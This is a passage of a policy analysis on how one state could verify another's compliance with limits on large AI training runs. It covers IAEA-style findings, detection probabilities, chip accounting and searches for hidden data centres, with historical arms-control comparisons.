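Baker and colleagues worked out what B would have to establish to verify compliance with rules on large-scale computing. They started with a framework used by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear programmes, and revised it until compliance followed logically from the separate findings.

A can break the rules on large uses of AI chips in four ways: it can declare a use falsely, honestly declare a use that the rules forbid, run undeclared work on declared chips, or run undeclared work on undeclared chips. B needs a finding to rule out each.

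| Finding | What B must establish | A breach of this kind |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | A really did the declared work as declared | A describes a training run as inference |
| 1B | The declared work meets the rules | A openly deploys a large model without testing it |
| 2A | Declared chips did no undeclared work | A leaves a run out of its records |
| 2B | A has no large undeclared clusters of chips | A trains a model in a secret data centre |

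The four claims together imply compliance. Suppose all four are true but A has carried out a forbidden run. By 2B, the run can't have used an undeclared cluster. By 2A, if it used declared chips, A must have declared the work. By 1A, the declaration must describe the run accurately. By 1B, work that fits that description meets the rules, which contradicts the assumption that the run was forbidden.

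This argument covers only large-scale computing, which Baker and colleagues define as computing that uses thousands of high-end chips for several months. A run of 10^26 FLOP fits that definition today because it takes about 7,100 B200s for 180 days. If later chips reduce that number to a few hundred, A and B will need findings about much smaller clusters.

The IAEA asks whether a state's declarations are correct and complete. Finding 1A corresponds to correctness. Findings 2A and 2B correspond to completeness, with 2A covering undeclared work in known places and 2B covering undeclared places. Nuclear inspectors learned the importance of completeness in Iraq. Before the 1991 Gulf War, they concentrated on material that states had declared, and regularly visited the Tuwaitha research centre near Baghdad. After the war, they discovered that Iraq had been pursuing a secret weapons programme,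 partly in other buildings at Tuwaitha. In 1997 the IAEA approved a model protocol that gave inspectors wider powers to look for undeclared activities. A data centre could likewise contain a declared hall of chips and an undeclared one next door, so Baker and colleagues include hidden clusters inside known data centres under 2B.

Finding 1B concerns whether A followed the rules, which is a separate question from whether its declaration is true. If A admits that it deployed an untested model, its declaration may be correct and complete, but A has still broken the agreement.

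### Applying the findings to A and B

Suppose A declares 40,000 H100s. It reports that 24,000 of them spent 180 days training one model with 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP, and that the other 16,000 ran inference. The agreement doesn't limit inference, but B can't ignore those 16,000 chips, because they are just enough for a second training run of about 10^26 FLOP.

For finding 1A, B has to confirm that the declared inference was in fact inference, and that the model A submitted for testing came out of the declared run. Otherwise A could submit a harmless model and deploy another. For finding 1B, B has to confirm that A declared the run before starting it and tested the model before deploying it. A could prove the first by giving B a cryptographic commitment to its training plan in advance, so that B can later check that the plan has not changed. For 2A, B has to confirm that the two declared jobs explain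 what all 40,000 chips did. For 2B, B has to look for several thousand more chips elsewhere.

If A wanted to show only that a particular model had passed its tests, B would need just two of the four findings, 1A and 1B. B has to search for undeclared work and hidden clusters because A also promised that there were no other large runs.

B can't reach any of these findings until some of the agreement's ordinary words are defined. A could train a model with 6 × 10^25 FLOP, stop, then continue with another 6 × 10^25, and claim that it had done two small runs. The parties could close this loophole by counting all the computation that went into a model, including any earlier model it started from. A might then claim that a model it had secretly part-trained was new. Training normally starts from random weights, so Harack and colleagues suggest requiring a developer that declares a new model to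 take its random numbers from a source the Verifier can check. B can then compare those numbers with a copy of the weights from the start of training.

"Deploy" is ambiguous too. If it means only release to the public, A's army could use an untested model for years. "Neither state" should cover private companies and computation on chips rented abroad. Otherwise a company from A could carry out the forbidden run in a third country, and B could find every chip in A without discovering the run. To check the wider rule, B would need information from the country where the chips are or from the company that rents them out.

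### The weakest finding sets the odds

A has to defeat only one of B's checks. Suppose B's probability of detection is 0.95 for a false declaration (1A), 0.9 for an openly declared breach (1B), 0.9 for undeclared work on declared chips (2A), and 0.4 for a hidden cluster (2B). If A knows roughly which check is weakest, it will build a hidden cluster, and B's chance of detecting the breach is about 0.4. Baker and colleagues call the least reliable part of such a system its "weak link".

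A secret data centre is never exposed to the checks on declared work, so combining all four probabilities makes B look more likely to catch a breach than it is. Their average is about 0.79. Multiplying the chances that each check fails gives 0.05 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.6, or 0.0003, but B would catch 99.97 per cent of breaches only if every breach had to escape all four checks.

B therefore gains almost nothing by raising its chance of catching false declarations from 0.95 to 0.99. If it added a second, independent way of finding hidden clusters that also worked 40 per cent of the time, its chance of finding one would rise to 0.64, and its overall chance of detecting cheating would rise too. The overall chance B needs depends on what A stands to gain. A chance of 0.4 is more than the one third that was enough to deter A in the original payoff table, but far less than the seven ninths required when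 A valued successful cheating at 10.

The rule assumes that A can choose any form of cheating. A hidden cluster of 16,000 H100s needs a building, more than 11 megawatts of power and a supply of chips that B hasn't traced. If A can't arrange all this, its best remaining options have a 0.9 chance of detection.

A may also do better by combining smaller breaches. It could perform half of the forbidden run on declared chips, without recording the work, and the other half in a hidden cluster of 8,000 H100s. Each half would be harder to detect than a whole run. If B has a 0.2 probability of noticing the unrecorded work and an independent 0.15 probability of noticing the smaller cluster, its chance of noticing at least one is 1 − 0.8 × 0.85 = 0.32, compared with 0.4 for a single large cluster. But splitting the run can also make detection more likely, because B needs to notice only one of the two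 breaches. With probabilities of 0.5 and 0.3, B's chance would rise to 0.65.

Splitting also leaves a gap in the argument. B might correctly conclude that A's declared chips did less than 10^26 FLOP of undeclared work, and that no hidden cluster could have performed 10^26 FLOP, even though the two together had reached that total. Baker and colleagues suggest lowering the threshold for each finding, for example by halving it each time one finding is split into two. Splitting the problem into four would halve the threshold twice, to 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP, or about 4,000 H100s for 180 days. Even if A spread a run of 10^26 FLOP across all four kinds of breach, at least one part would have to be that large. However, B would have to detect breaches a quarter of the size, which are harder to distinguish from measurement error, and A would have to open more of its permitted work to inspection.

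## Deciding how much certainty is needed and how much may be revealed

No system of checks catches every breach, so A and B have to agree on how much doubt they can accept. Before they choose any equipment, they need to set four numbers: the smallest breach that matters, the chance of detecting it, the time detection may take, and the rate of false alarms. Otherwise, each side can call its preferred method adequate.

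### The nuclear model

The IAEA already plans its nuclear inspections around numbers like these. The 2022 edition of its Safeguards Glossary defines a "significant quantity" as the approximate amount of material from which a state might be able to make a nuclear explosive. This is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235. Inspectors look for the sudden loss of such an amount, and for "protracted diversion", in which a state removes small amounts that eventually add up to it.

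The obvious counterpart for A and B is 10^26 FLOP. The figure for each of B's checks is a quarter of that, 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP, because A could split a run across all four kinds of breach. To catch the equivalent of protracted diversion, B has to count FLOP over the whole life of a model.

B gains nothing from a limit that is too low for its methods to enforce. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) use "enforcement breaking point" for the point at which a falling limit becomes too low for a method to enforce. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail at a higher limit than the control of known chips.

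The IAEA bases its timing on how long a state would need to turn diverted material into metal parts for a weapon. A comparable figure for A is the time it would need to pass 10^26 FLOP, assuming its chips run at 40 per cent of peak.

| Nuclear material | Time to weapon parts | A's starting point | Time to pass 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium metal | 7–10 days | Saved model with 9 × 10^25 FLOP in it, 40,000 H100s | About 7 days |
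| Plutonium in used reactor fuel | 1–3 months | New model, 40,000 H100s | About 72 days |
| Low-enriched uranium | 3–12 months | New model, 16,000 H100s | About 180 days |

The first row creates a problem for B because the agreement allows A to train a model to 9 × 10^25 FLOP without declaring it, and another week of training would then break the rule. B would have to monitor such models almost continuously, or persuade A to store them where both sides can watch them.

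The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* quotes an IAEA definition that allows slower detection in states where the agency has found no undeclared material or activities. Allowing more time makes sense if a state that diverts used fuel still needs a secret plant to process it. But a state with 40,000 declared AI chips could misuse them without a secret plant, so a verifier shouldn't relax its checks on those chips just because it trusts its search for hidden chips.

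In practice the IAEA gives more weight to its quantity goal than to its timeliness goal, according to FDD (2017), a Washington think tank. A and B have good reason to give timeliness at least as much weight as quantity, since A can copy a finished model and no inspector could be sure of recovering every copy. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, an article for War on the Rocks, points out that discovering a run only after the model has been copied gives a Verifier information but no warning.

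Any fixed number of days will also become too long as chips accumulate. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries that pause development of their most advanced AI while their computing power continues to double every six months. At the start, a rival six months behind would need 12 months to catch the paused leader in secret. After two years, it would need only 5.74 months. The less time the leader has to respond, the more monitoring it takes to deter the rival. In Gan's main example, after 18.9 months the monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement would remain worthwhile until month 31.8. These dates come from an illustrative scenario with assumed payoffs and are not forecasts, but growing computing power would have the same effect on A and B.

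A reasonable set of goals for their agreement might be:

| Quantity | Goal |
|---|---|
| Size of breach | 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP, counted over a model's whole life |
| Time to detection | Half the time A would need to pass 10^26 FLOP |
| Chance of detection in that time | 80 per cent, for whichever way of cheating is safest for A |
| False alarms | At most a 5 per cent chance per year, for all checks together |

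### How many records to check

Suppose A has falsified a fraction f of its job records and B examines n of them at random. Each record B draws has a chance of 1 − f of being genuine, so the chance that all n are genuine is (1 − f)^n. B's chance of finding at least one false record is therefore

P = 1 − (1 − f)^n

Rearranging this gives the sample size B needs, n = ln(1 − P) ÷ ln(1 − f). If A has falsified 1 per cent of its records, B needs to sample 299 records for a 95 per cent chance of detection.

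| Share of records falsified | Samples for 50% detection | Samples for 95% detection | Samples for 99% detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7 | 29 | 44 |
| 1% | 69 | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 693 | 2,995 | 4,603 |

The total number of records hardly matters if it is large, so B needs about 299 samples whether A declares 100,000 jobs or ten million. The sample B needs depends much more on the share of records that are false, which A controls. If A hid the entire forbidden run in one false record among 100,000, a sample of 299 would have only a 0.3 per cent chance of including it.

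B can prevent this by sampling hours of chip time instead of records. Over 180 days, a forbidden run of 10^26 FLOP would take up 40 per cent of the chip time on A's 40,000 H100s, however A recorded it. Six random draws would have a 95 per cent chance of hitting the run at least once. A breach of 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP would take up 10 per cent of the time, and B would need 29 draws for the same chance of hitting it. So few draws are enough only if B can tell what a chip was doing in the hour it picks, which is much harder than drawing the sample.

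The formula does not work for hidden clusters, because B has no list to sample from. Nuclear inspectors faced the same problem after they missed Iraq's secret programme. In *Quantifying Detection Probabilities for Proliferation Activities in Undeclared Facilities*, Listner, Canty and colleagues tried to estimate the chance of detecting activity at sites a state has not declared. Their estimate depends on judgements about how the state would hide the site, so B should trust it less than a figure from random sampling.

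### What chance of detection deters A

A does better to comply when p, B's chance of detecting cheating, exceeds G ÷ (G + L), where G is A's gain from undetected cheating and L is A's loss if caught. With the original payoffs (G = 1, L = 2), the threshold is one third. If A valued successful cheating at 10, the threshold would be about 78 per cent, just below the proposed goal of 80 per cent.

A detection that comes too late to affect the outcome doesn't count towards p. Suppose a forbidden run takes six months and B has an independent 20 per cent chance of noticing it each month. B's chance of noticing it before it ends is 1 − 0.8^6, or 74 per cent. But if B needs three months to respond, only the first three months count, and the chance falls to 49 per cent. That is enough to deter A in the original game, but not if A values successful cheating at 10.

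False alarms weaken deterrence too, because A may suffer the penalty even if it complies. If B wrongly accuses a compliant A with probability a, and A then loses L, the threshold rises to (G + aL) ÷ (G + L). With the original payoffs, a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent raises the threshold from 33 to 37 per cent, and a rate of 50 per cent raises it to 67 per cent.

### When an alarm is probably wrong

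Suppose B believes there is a 5 per cent chance that A is cheating in any given year. B's checks raise an alarm in 90 per cent of years in which A cheats and in 5 per cent of years in which it doesn't. Over 1,000 years, A would on average cheat in 50, leading to 45 correct alarms, and comply in 950, leading to 47.5 false ones. About 49 per cent of alarms (45 out of 92.5) would therefore be correct.

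The answer depends heavily on what B believed beforehand. An official who already put the chance that A was cheating at 50 per cent would raise it to 95 per cent after the same alarm. Two honest advisers could therefore disagree about a finding even if they agreed on how well every instrument worked.

A second alarm from an independent check would raise the probability that A is cheating from 49 to 94 per cent. Reading the same faulty meter again would not raise it. If there is no alarm, the probability falls from 5 per cent to about 0.5 per cent, so B learns a good deal from checks that find nothing.

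The 5 per cent false-alarm rate above is for a whole year. If B checked 40 data centres every month and each check had a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, it could expect 24 false alarms a year. To keep the chance of any false alarm in a year to 5 per cent, B would need checks that each give a false alarm only about once in 9,400 times. Few instruments are likely to be that good, so B needs a routine way to investigate odd readings before it treats them as grounds for an accusation.

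### Adding layers

B can improve its chances by using several methods that don't depend on one another. Baker and colleagues describe six "largely independent" layers, each of which could in principle check all four findings:

1. security features built into the AI chips
2. network taps, which record data passing between chips
3. analog sensors, such as power meters
4. whistleblower programmes
5. interviews with staff
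6. national intelligence

Suppose three independent layers each have a 50 per cent chance of detecting the kind of cheating A has chosen. All three miss it with probability 0.5^3, or 12.5 per cent, so B detects the breach 87.5 per cent of the time. But each added layer also raises the overall chance of a false alarm. In the table, each layer is assumed to have a 5 per cent false-alarm rate, and B again starts with a 5 per cent suspicion that A is cheating.

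| B's rule | Detects a breach | False alarm if A is honest | Chance that an alarm is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer only | 50% | 5% | 34% |
| Three layers, one alarm is enough | 87.5% | 14% | 24% |
| Three layers, two must agree | 50% | 0.7% | 78% |

If B acts on any single alarm, it will catch most breaches, but most of its accusations against A will be wrong. If B waits for alarms from two layers, it will catch no more breaches than one layer alone would, but its accusations will be much more reliable. B could use both rules, asking A for an explanation after one alarm and making a formal accusation only after two.

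Shared weaknesses reduce the benefit of adding layers. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that A has secretly defeated something that all three layers rely on, in which case they all fail. Otherwise, each detects a breach 62.5 per cent of the time, so each still detects 50 per cent overall. Together they now detect 76 per cent of breaches instead of 87.5 per cent. In Baker and colleagues' scheme, network taps and analog sensors may both need a secure computing cluster to analyse their data, and a small, loyal team could defeat both whistleblower programmes and interviews. B should therefore prefer, for example, one layer that relies on chips, one on external devices and one on people, rather than three that all rely on people.

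### What inspection gives away

More access usually gives B a better chance of detecting a breach, but it also shows B more of what A wants to hide. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that this tradeoff is the main obstacle to arms control. In Coe and Vaynman's theory, A's activities must be transparent enough for B to deter cheating, but B must not learn so much that it would rather exploit the information than keep the agreement.

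Leaving out the discount they apply to future payoffs, their transparency requirement is

[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ λM − k

Here λ is the chance that a secret arms programme succeeds in one period, and τ is the chance that the other state detects it. S is the value the agreement creates for the two states together, M is what the cheating state gains from its new weapons compared with being punished, and k is the cost of the programme. The left-hand side is the most the cheating state can lose times the chance of losing it, either because the new weapons become known or because monitoring reveals the programme first. The right-hand side is the temptation to cheat.

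With invented values of S = 2, M = 10, k = 0.2 and λ = 0.1, monitoring must detect cheating at least a third of the time. If the programme is twice as likely to succeed in each period, so that λ = 0.2, monitoring must detect it seven eighths of the time. If any monitoring with a detection rate above 60 per cent would reveal too many military secrets, an agreement is possible only in the first case.

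Coe and Vaynman find that if transparency did not conflict with security, some agreement would always be possible, however great the temptation to cheat, because the Prover could safely allow as much monitoring as necessary. They add that monitoring would never have to be perfect. But they treat its financial cost as negligible, whereas Gan counts that cost and leaves out the secrets that monitoring reveals. A and B would have to consider both the cost and the secrets revealed.

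Coe and Vaynman support the theory with three historical cases. Between the world wars, Britain opposed inspections partly because they would have shown how poorly prepared its forces were, which would have made France doubt Britain's promise to help against Germany. In Iraq, the agency that hid weapons programmes also guarded Saddam Hussein, so inspectors could not investigate the concealment without learning about his security. During the Cold War, most agreements covered weapons that each side could count from outside the other's territory.

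A large data centre presents a similar problem because the same chips may serve a company's customers, an intelligence agency and the army. Daley notes that by monitoring the chips, B could learn how quickly A can mobilise its computing power and where the bottlenecks are. Researchers have only rough estimates of which methods give the most assurance while revealing the least. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), for example, ranks 28 methods and counts loss of privacy among their drawbacks, but bases the ranking on an informal assessment.

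### Three inspections or seven

The dispute over a nuclear test ban shows how hard it can be to agree on how many inspections to allow. Seismograph readings could not always distinguish a small underground test from an earthquake, so the United States wanted to inspect the sites of suspicious tremors in the Soviet Union. According to TIME, the United States suggested 20 inspections in 1960, and the Soviet Union offered three. The Soviet Union withdrew its offer in November 1961, saying the West only wanted to send in "NATO spies".

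In a letter to Kennedy on 19 December 1962, Khrushchev dropped his absolute opposition to inspections but would accept no more than two or three a year, according to the Arms Control Association. Kennedy replied that the United States had already reduced its demand from between twelve and twenty to between eight and ten, and assured him that he would keep the inspections separate from other national aims. By February 1963 the American demand was seven. In April, Britain and the United States proposed a fixed total spread over seven years. *Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test Ban*, a press report from that month, put the total at 30, or slightly more than four a year.

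How much the difference between three and seven inspections mattered depended on the number of suspicious tremors. Suppose that one suspicious tremor in a year is really a test and that inspectors choose sites at random. If there are 100 suspicious tremors, three inspections have a 3 per cent chance of finding the test and seven have a 7 per cent chance, so neither number is much of a deterrent. If better seismographs reduce the suspicious tremors to ten, the chances are 30 and 70 per cent, and the choice could decide whether cheating is worth the risk. If only four remain, even three inspections have a 75 per cent chance.

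In March 1963, The Harvard Crimson reported that advances in seismology had made the American insistence on inspections seem unwarranted, although Washington still believed that the Soviet Union could hide underground tests below five kilotons. Kennedy's officials disagreed about how many inspections they needed, according to *Summary of Print Volume VII*, from the State Department's Office of the Historian. Daley regards both three and seven inspections as political judgements about how much uncertainty a government should accept.

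The negotiators never settled on a number. They left underground tests out of the 1963 treaty, which removed the need for inspections, as the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* explains. A and B could do something similar by raising their limit until satellites and spies were enough to check it. But the agreement would then not cover smaller runs, which might include the ones that worry them most.

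### Can better monitoring make agreement harder?

Daley argues that solving one verification problem in AI can make another worse. Suppose A fears spying and so gives B only monthly totals of its chip use. B is still uncertain, so it uses better AI software to analyse the totals. The software may help B detect a forbidden run, but it may also reveal when A's laboratories conduct experiments and how often their chips break down. A then worries about what B could learn from the stored data with better software in five years, so it offers less. Meanwhile, opponents of the agreement in B's legislature point to the remaining uncertainty and demand more access.

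History only partly supports this argument. Coe and Vaynman credit spy satellites with making the first US–Soviet agreement on strategic arms possible, after a similar proposal had failed in 1964. Better monitoring helped because the satellites could count missile silos without anyone entering a Soviet base. Daley's warning applies most strongly to data that A has to hand over, since A can withhold that data if B gets better at analysing it. For large data centres that B can see from space, the satellite case may be the better guide.

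Daley proposes that monitoring should have "filterability", meaning that the monitored party could check what the verifier's instruments had collected, kept and passed on, and the verifier would receive the answer about compliance separately from everything else. He accepts that some information will always leak, and that the system's ability to withstand a hostile state remains a conjecture.

### What confidential methods have to assume

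The main reply to Coe and Vaynman is that the two sides can design a check that reveals almost nothing except whether the Prover complied. The 1987 treaty that banned American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles provides a precedent. Early in the talks, the United States proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised it could not accept them on its own territory. The two sides later agreed on narrower inspections, which included a sensor at a missile factory. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) reports that the sensor distinguished missile types by the neutrons they gave off, so it could identify a banned missile without exposing the technical details of permitted ones.

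For AI, Baker and colleagues suggest running agreed tests on A's secret models and data inside secure hardware that releases only a short result, such as pass or fail. B could not steal a model this way, because a thousand pass-or-fail results contain at most 1,000 bits of information, while the weights of a trillion-parameter model take up about 16 trillion bits. But B could learn smaller secrets. With ten well-chosen yes-or-no questions, it could work out which of 1,024 size ranges one of A's training runs fell into. The agreement would therefore have to limit which questions B may ask and how many.

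This reply also assumes that both sides can trust the hardware. Baker and colleagues expect current versions to be hackable. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to record the data entering and leaving a cluster, without needing a processor that both sides trust. The record would help B establish what declared chips did, but B would still need a confidential way to test whether that work complied with the rules.

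The check must also take a manageable amount of computation. If B had to repeat most of a training run to check it, the two states would need a second data centre almost as powerful as the first. Ideally, B would do far less work than A did and learn nothing except the answer. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) points to known limits on such short checks when a computation queries an outside source, even if secrecy isn't required.

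A promise that a model is safe may be hard to turn into a test, because AI has no measurement, like a neutron count, that experts on both sides would accept as proof of danger. Even with a perfect test, the two governments would have to agree on how much remaining risk to accept, which Kennedy and Khrushchev failed to do.

Finally, confidential computing protects A's secrets only at sites where A has declared chips. If B suspects a hidden cluster on a military base, it may want to send in an inspector, who could see aircraft, radar and guards as well as any computers.

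## Finding undeclared chips and data centres

B can look for chips missing from A's declaration in two ways. It can add up the chips that A could have obtained and subtract those it can locate, or it can search A's territory for buildings that might contain AI chips. The count depends on records from factories and dealers. The search can rely on satellites, so it needs less help from A. Either method alone could miss a cluster big enough for the forbidden run.

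### Balancing the books

Suppose that A has bought or made 1,000,000 H100s. It declares 950,000 and shows B the remains of 30,000 that it has destroyed.

missing chips = 1,000,000 − 950,000 − 30,000 = 20,000

If B could account for 98 per cent of A's one million chips, the missing 20,000 would be more than enough for the forbidden run, since 16,000 H100s can perform 10^26 FLOP in 180 days. To rule out the smaller breach that B wants to detect, 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP, B would have to get the gap below about 4,000 chips, or 0.4 per cent of the total. If A had ten million chips, B could leave no more than 0.04 per cent unaccounted for.

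The IAEA calculates a similar figure for nuclear plants, called "material unaccounted for". Inspectors take the stock at the start of a period, add what came in, subtract what went out, and compare the result with what they find at the end. In plants that process powders and liquids, the figure is rarely zero, because every measurement has some error. At a plant that handled 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and measured it to within 1 per cent, the error could be as large as 80 kilograms, ten times the significant quantity.

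Chips are more like sealed fuel rods, which inspectors can count one by one. An honest and careful count should account for every chip, so A must explain each missing one to B. However, B can estimate the likely error of a weighing scale much better than that of a dealer's paperwork.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes a registry that would give every powerful chip a cryptographic identifier when it is made, then record each change of owner and location. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes holding the last recorded owner responsible for a chip that disappears, which would give dealers a reason to find out who their customers are.

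B can test A's entries by choosing serial numbers at random and asking to see the chips. If 16,000 of the 950,000 declared chips were not at their declared sites, a sample of 177 would have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of them. For 4,000 absent chips, B would need a sample of about 710. A could try to show B the same chips at two sites, so B should visit both at once or read the identifiers electronically. Printed labels are not enough because anyone can copy them. Sampling cannot detect the 20,000 chips that A left out, because B chooses only from the declared serial numbers.

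Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, estimate that governments could set up an ownership and location registry in less than a year. Inspectors would count the chips and then use cameras to check that none left the building. Timing a chip's replies to signals from servers in known places could also help to verify its location. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within a thousandth of a second is at most 150 kilometres from the server. They expect this method to take at least two more years, because a thief who extracted the chip's secret key could send the replies from a different chip.

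B should also insist on seeing broken chips before removing them from its records. If A reported 30,000 failures and half of those chips still worked, A would have 15,000 working chips that B had stopped tracking.

### Factories, old stock and smuggling

New chips are easier to track than old ones because few companies can make them. Scher and Thiergart count fewer than 20 factories that produce advanced AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten add that only three companies make the fast memory these chips need, and only one, ASML, makes the most advanced machines for printing their circuits. They consider a secret factory for leading AI chips infeasible at present.

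A may not need a secret factory if it can understate the output of a known one. About 60 large AI chips fit on a standard silicon wafer, but many turn out faulty. Suppose A processes 10,000 wafers and reports that half of the 600,000 chips work. If 55 per cent really work, A has 30,000 chips that B doesn't know about, even though B has counted every wafer correctly. B could check the reported output against the factory's test results, if it has access to them, or against A's purchases of memory. The memory comparison is less useful if A makes its own.

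Nobody has complete records of the chips already sold. Koopmanschap and Barten cite the research organisation Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them and attributed another 1.1 million to China without naming the owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could reduce the unexplained total to around a million, but that is still about 60 times what A needs. Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't reveal where it is. Epoch AI's catalogue of large data centres covers only 15 per cent of the chips, but it leaves out smaller sites and relies on public sources, so a government that could demand company records should do better.

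*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes an agreement that treats finding existing chips as a separate task. Smuggling makes that task harder. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought computing power equal to 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch AI made one estimate from reports of chips leaving legal supply chains, with a median of 530,000, and another from reports of sales inside China, with a median of 700,000. It is somewhat reassuring that the two are close, but they rely on some of the same cases. The main uncertainty is how much smuggling goes undetected, and Epoch AI allows for a detection rate between 10 and 80 per cent.

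One of its cases is a chip balance that failed in practice. According to a Bloomberg investigation, Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia found equipment equivalent to only about 86,000 at the company's sites. That gap of about 50,000 is more than three times the number of H100s in the example cluster. It doesn't prove that the chips went to China, and Epoch AI's estimate allows that none did.

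Auditors could use paperwork to trace a random sample of chips from the manufacturer to the final building, as *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) suggests, since tracing every chip through every dealer and country would not be feasible. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* argues that random audits would probably be enough because a large training run needs so many chips. The arithmetic supports this for a single country's stock. If 20,000 of A's 1,000,000 chips were missing, 149 random checks would have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one of them. But if 16,000 were missing among 20.2 million worldwide, auditors would have to trace about 3,800 chips for the same chance, and some of the records would be forged.

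Smuggling also gives A a reason to lie about its chips even if it has no forbidden training run to hide. If A's companies hold smuggled chips, a full declaration could expose their suppliers to prosecution. The parties could offer an amnesty for chips declared by a certain date. Without one, B might find many chips unaccounted for and be unable to tell whether A was hiding a training run or protecting smugglers.

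### Searching from outside

If 20,000 chips are missing, B can look for the building that houses them. Its size depends on how much electricity the chips use. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, estimate that 100,000 H100s would draw about 150 megawatts, including servers and networking, or 1.5 kilowatts each. Scher and Thiergart's figure works out to 1.2 kilowatts per chip, and Koopmanschap and Barten's to 1 kilowatt. At 1.4 kilowatts each, the 16,000 chips in the example would draw about 22 megawatts, the same as 20,000 American homes use.

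All of that electricity turns into heat, and the cooling equipment is often the easiest part of a data centre to recognise in a satellite image. Koopmanschap and Barten use this equipment to estimate how small a data centre must be to look like any other building.

| Size in H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling equipment | Can satellites find it if nobody hides it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or a large water-cooled plant, unusual for so small a building | Mostly |
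| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled units like those at a hospital or hotel | Much less reliably |
| 100 | 100 kW | Ordinary air conditioning on a 12-metre container | No |

The example cluster is above the 10-megawatt threshold, so B has a fair chance of finding it if A has done nothing to disguise it. However, the evidence for that threshold is limited to a test of one image-recognition program, which found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed the four below. The largest of those four drew 3.2 megawatts, so the test doesn't show whether the program can find data centres between 3.2 and 10 megawatts.

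That range matters a great deal to B. The 4,000 H100s needed for the smaller breach would draw 5.6 megawatts. If A carried out the whole forbidden run on 3,500 B200s over a year, the cluster would draw 7 megawatts, assuming 2 kilowatts for each chip and its share of other equipment.

Electricity records provide a separate check. A data centre training a model draws nearly the same power day and night, unlike an office or a school. Smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also draw steady power, and the US government has identified 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States. B could use the records to shorten a list of suspicious buildings if A's electricity companies cooperate. A could avoid the records by generating its own power. Scher and Thiergart note that the US Navy has at least 100 reactors, each producing from tens to low hundreds of megawatts, so one of the larger ones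 could run the example cluster.

Purchases may also leave a trail. Epoch AI's smuggling cases include 10,000 H100s worth $250 million. At that price, 16,000 would cost $400 million. The cluster would also need hundreds of network switches, transformers and cooling equipment. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) recommends monitoring purchases of data-centre equipment for this reason. Banks could report large payments for chips, and customs officers could look for imports that exceed what a region's declared data centres need. Such records would probably be more useful for catching a private smuggler than a government, which can pay through front companies and tell its customs service to ignore the shipments.

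### How much can B rely on the search?

Over the past two years, researchers have become more doubtful about searching for hidden data centres. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) described ten verification methods and sorted them by how much cooperation they require. Five need little or none: remote sensing, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs data and financial intelligence. The other five are three types of inspection and two types of self-reporting chip. Wasil and colleagues considered infrared images particularly promising because the heat from AI chips is hard to hide. They listed ways to evade each method but did not estimate how large a data centre had to be for the method to work.

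Three months later, Scher and Thiergart argued that a Verifier should mainly track chips and treat the search for secret data centres as a backup. They thought a search might work for sites with more than 50,000 chips, but that a state could probably hide one with 5,000. They also pointed out that most data centres contain no AI chips, so inspecting them all would intrude on much unrelated work.

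Koopmanschap and Barten, writing in July 2026, compared eight proposals for controlling AI hardware. Six included satellite surveillance, and two offered no method of finding hidden computing power. They seem more optimistic than Scher and Thiergart, since they think undisguised sites with 10,000 H100s are mostly detectable. But they concede that if a state hides its data centres, nobody can rule out sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s. Their analysis also excludes gaming chips and political obstacles, and they note that intelligence agencies may have better methods than the published ones. So on either pair's analysis, B could not be sure of finding 16,000 chips that a determined government had hidden.

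Putting a data centre under the sea shows how A could defeat one method and expose itself to another. Teague and colleagues estimate the warming of the sea's surface roughly as follows:

temperature rise = heat ÷ (heat capacity of seawater × current speed × width of site × depth of mixing)

A 200-megawatt site 100 metres wide would warm the sea surface by 0.3 °C, assuming a current of 0.17 metres per second that mixes the top 10 metres of water. This is no more than the sea's natural variation. Under the same assumptions, the 22-megawatt cluster would warm the surface by only about 0.03 °C. Microphones would have to be within roughly 5 to 20 kilometres to pick up the hum of the cluster's transformers, which sounds much like that of a wind farm.

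But A would first have to build pressure-resistant containers and lay a power cable, using one of the perhaps 20 to 30 suitable ships in the world. Then it would have to keep the chips running. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s, almost exactly the size of the example cluster, the run suffered 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. At that rate, A could expect about 1,400 in 180 days. It could install a lot of spare equipment or send boats to make repairs, which B might notice. Teague and colleagues conclude that a mine or an ordinary industrial building would be an easier hiding place.

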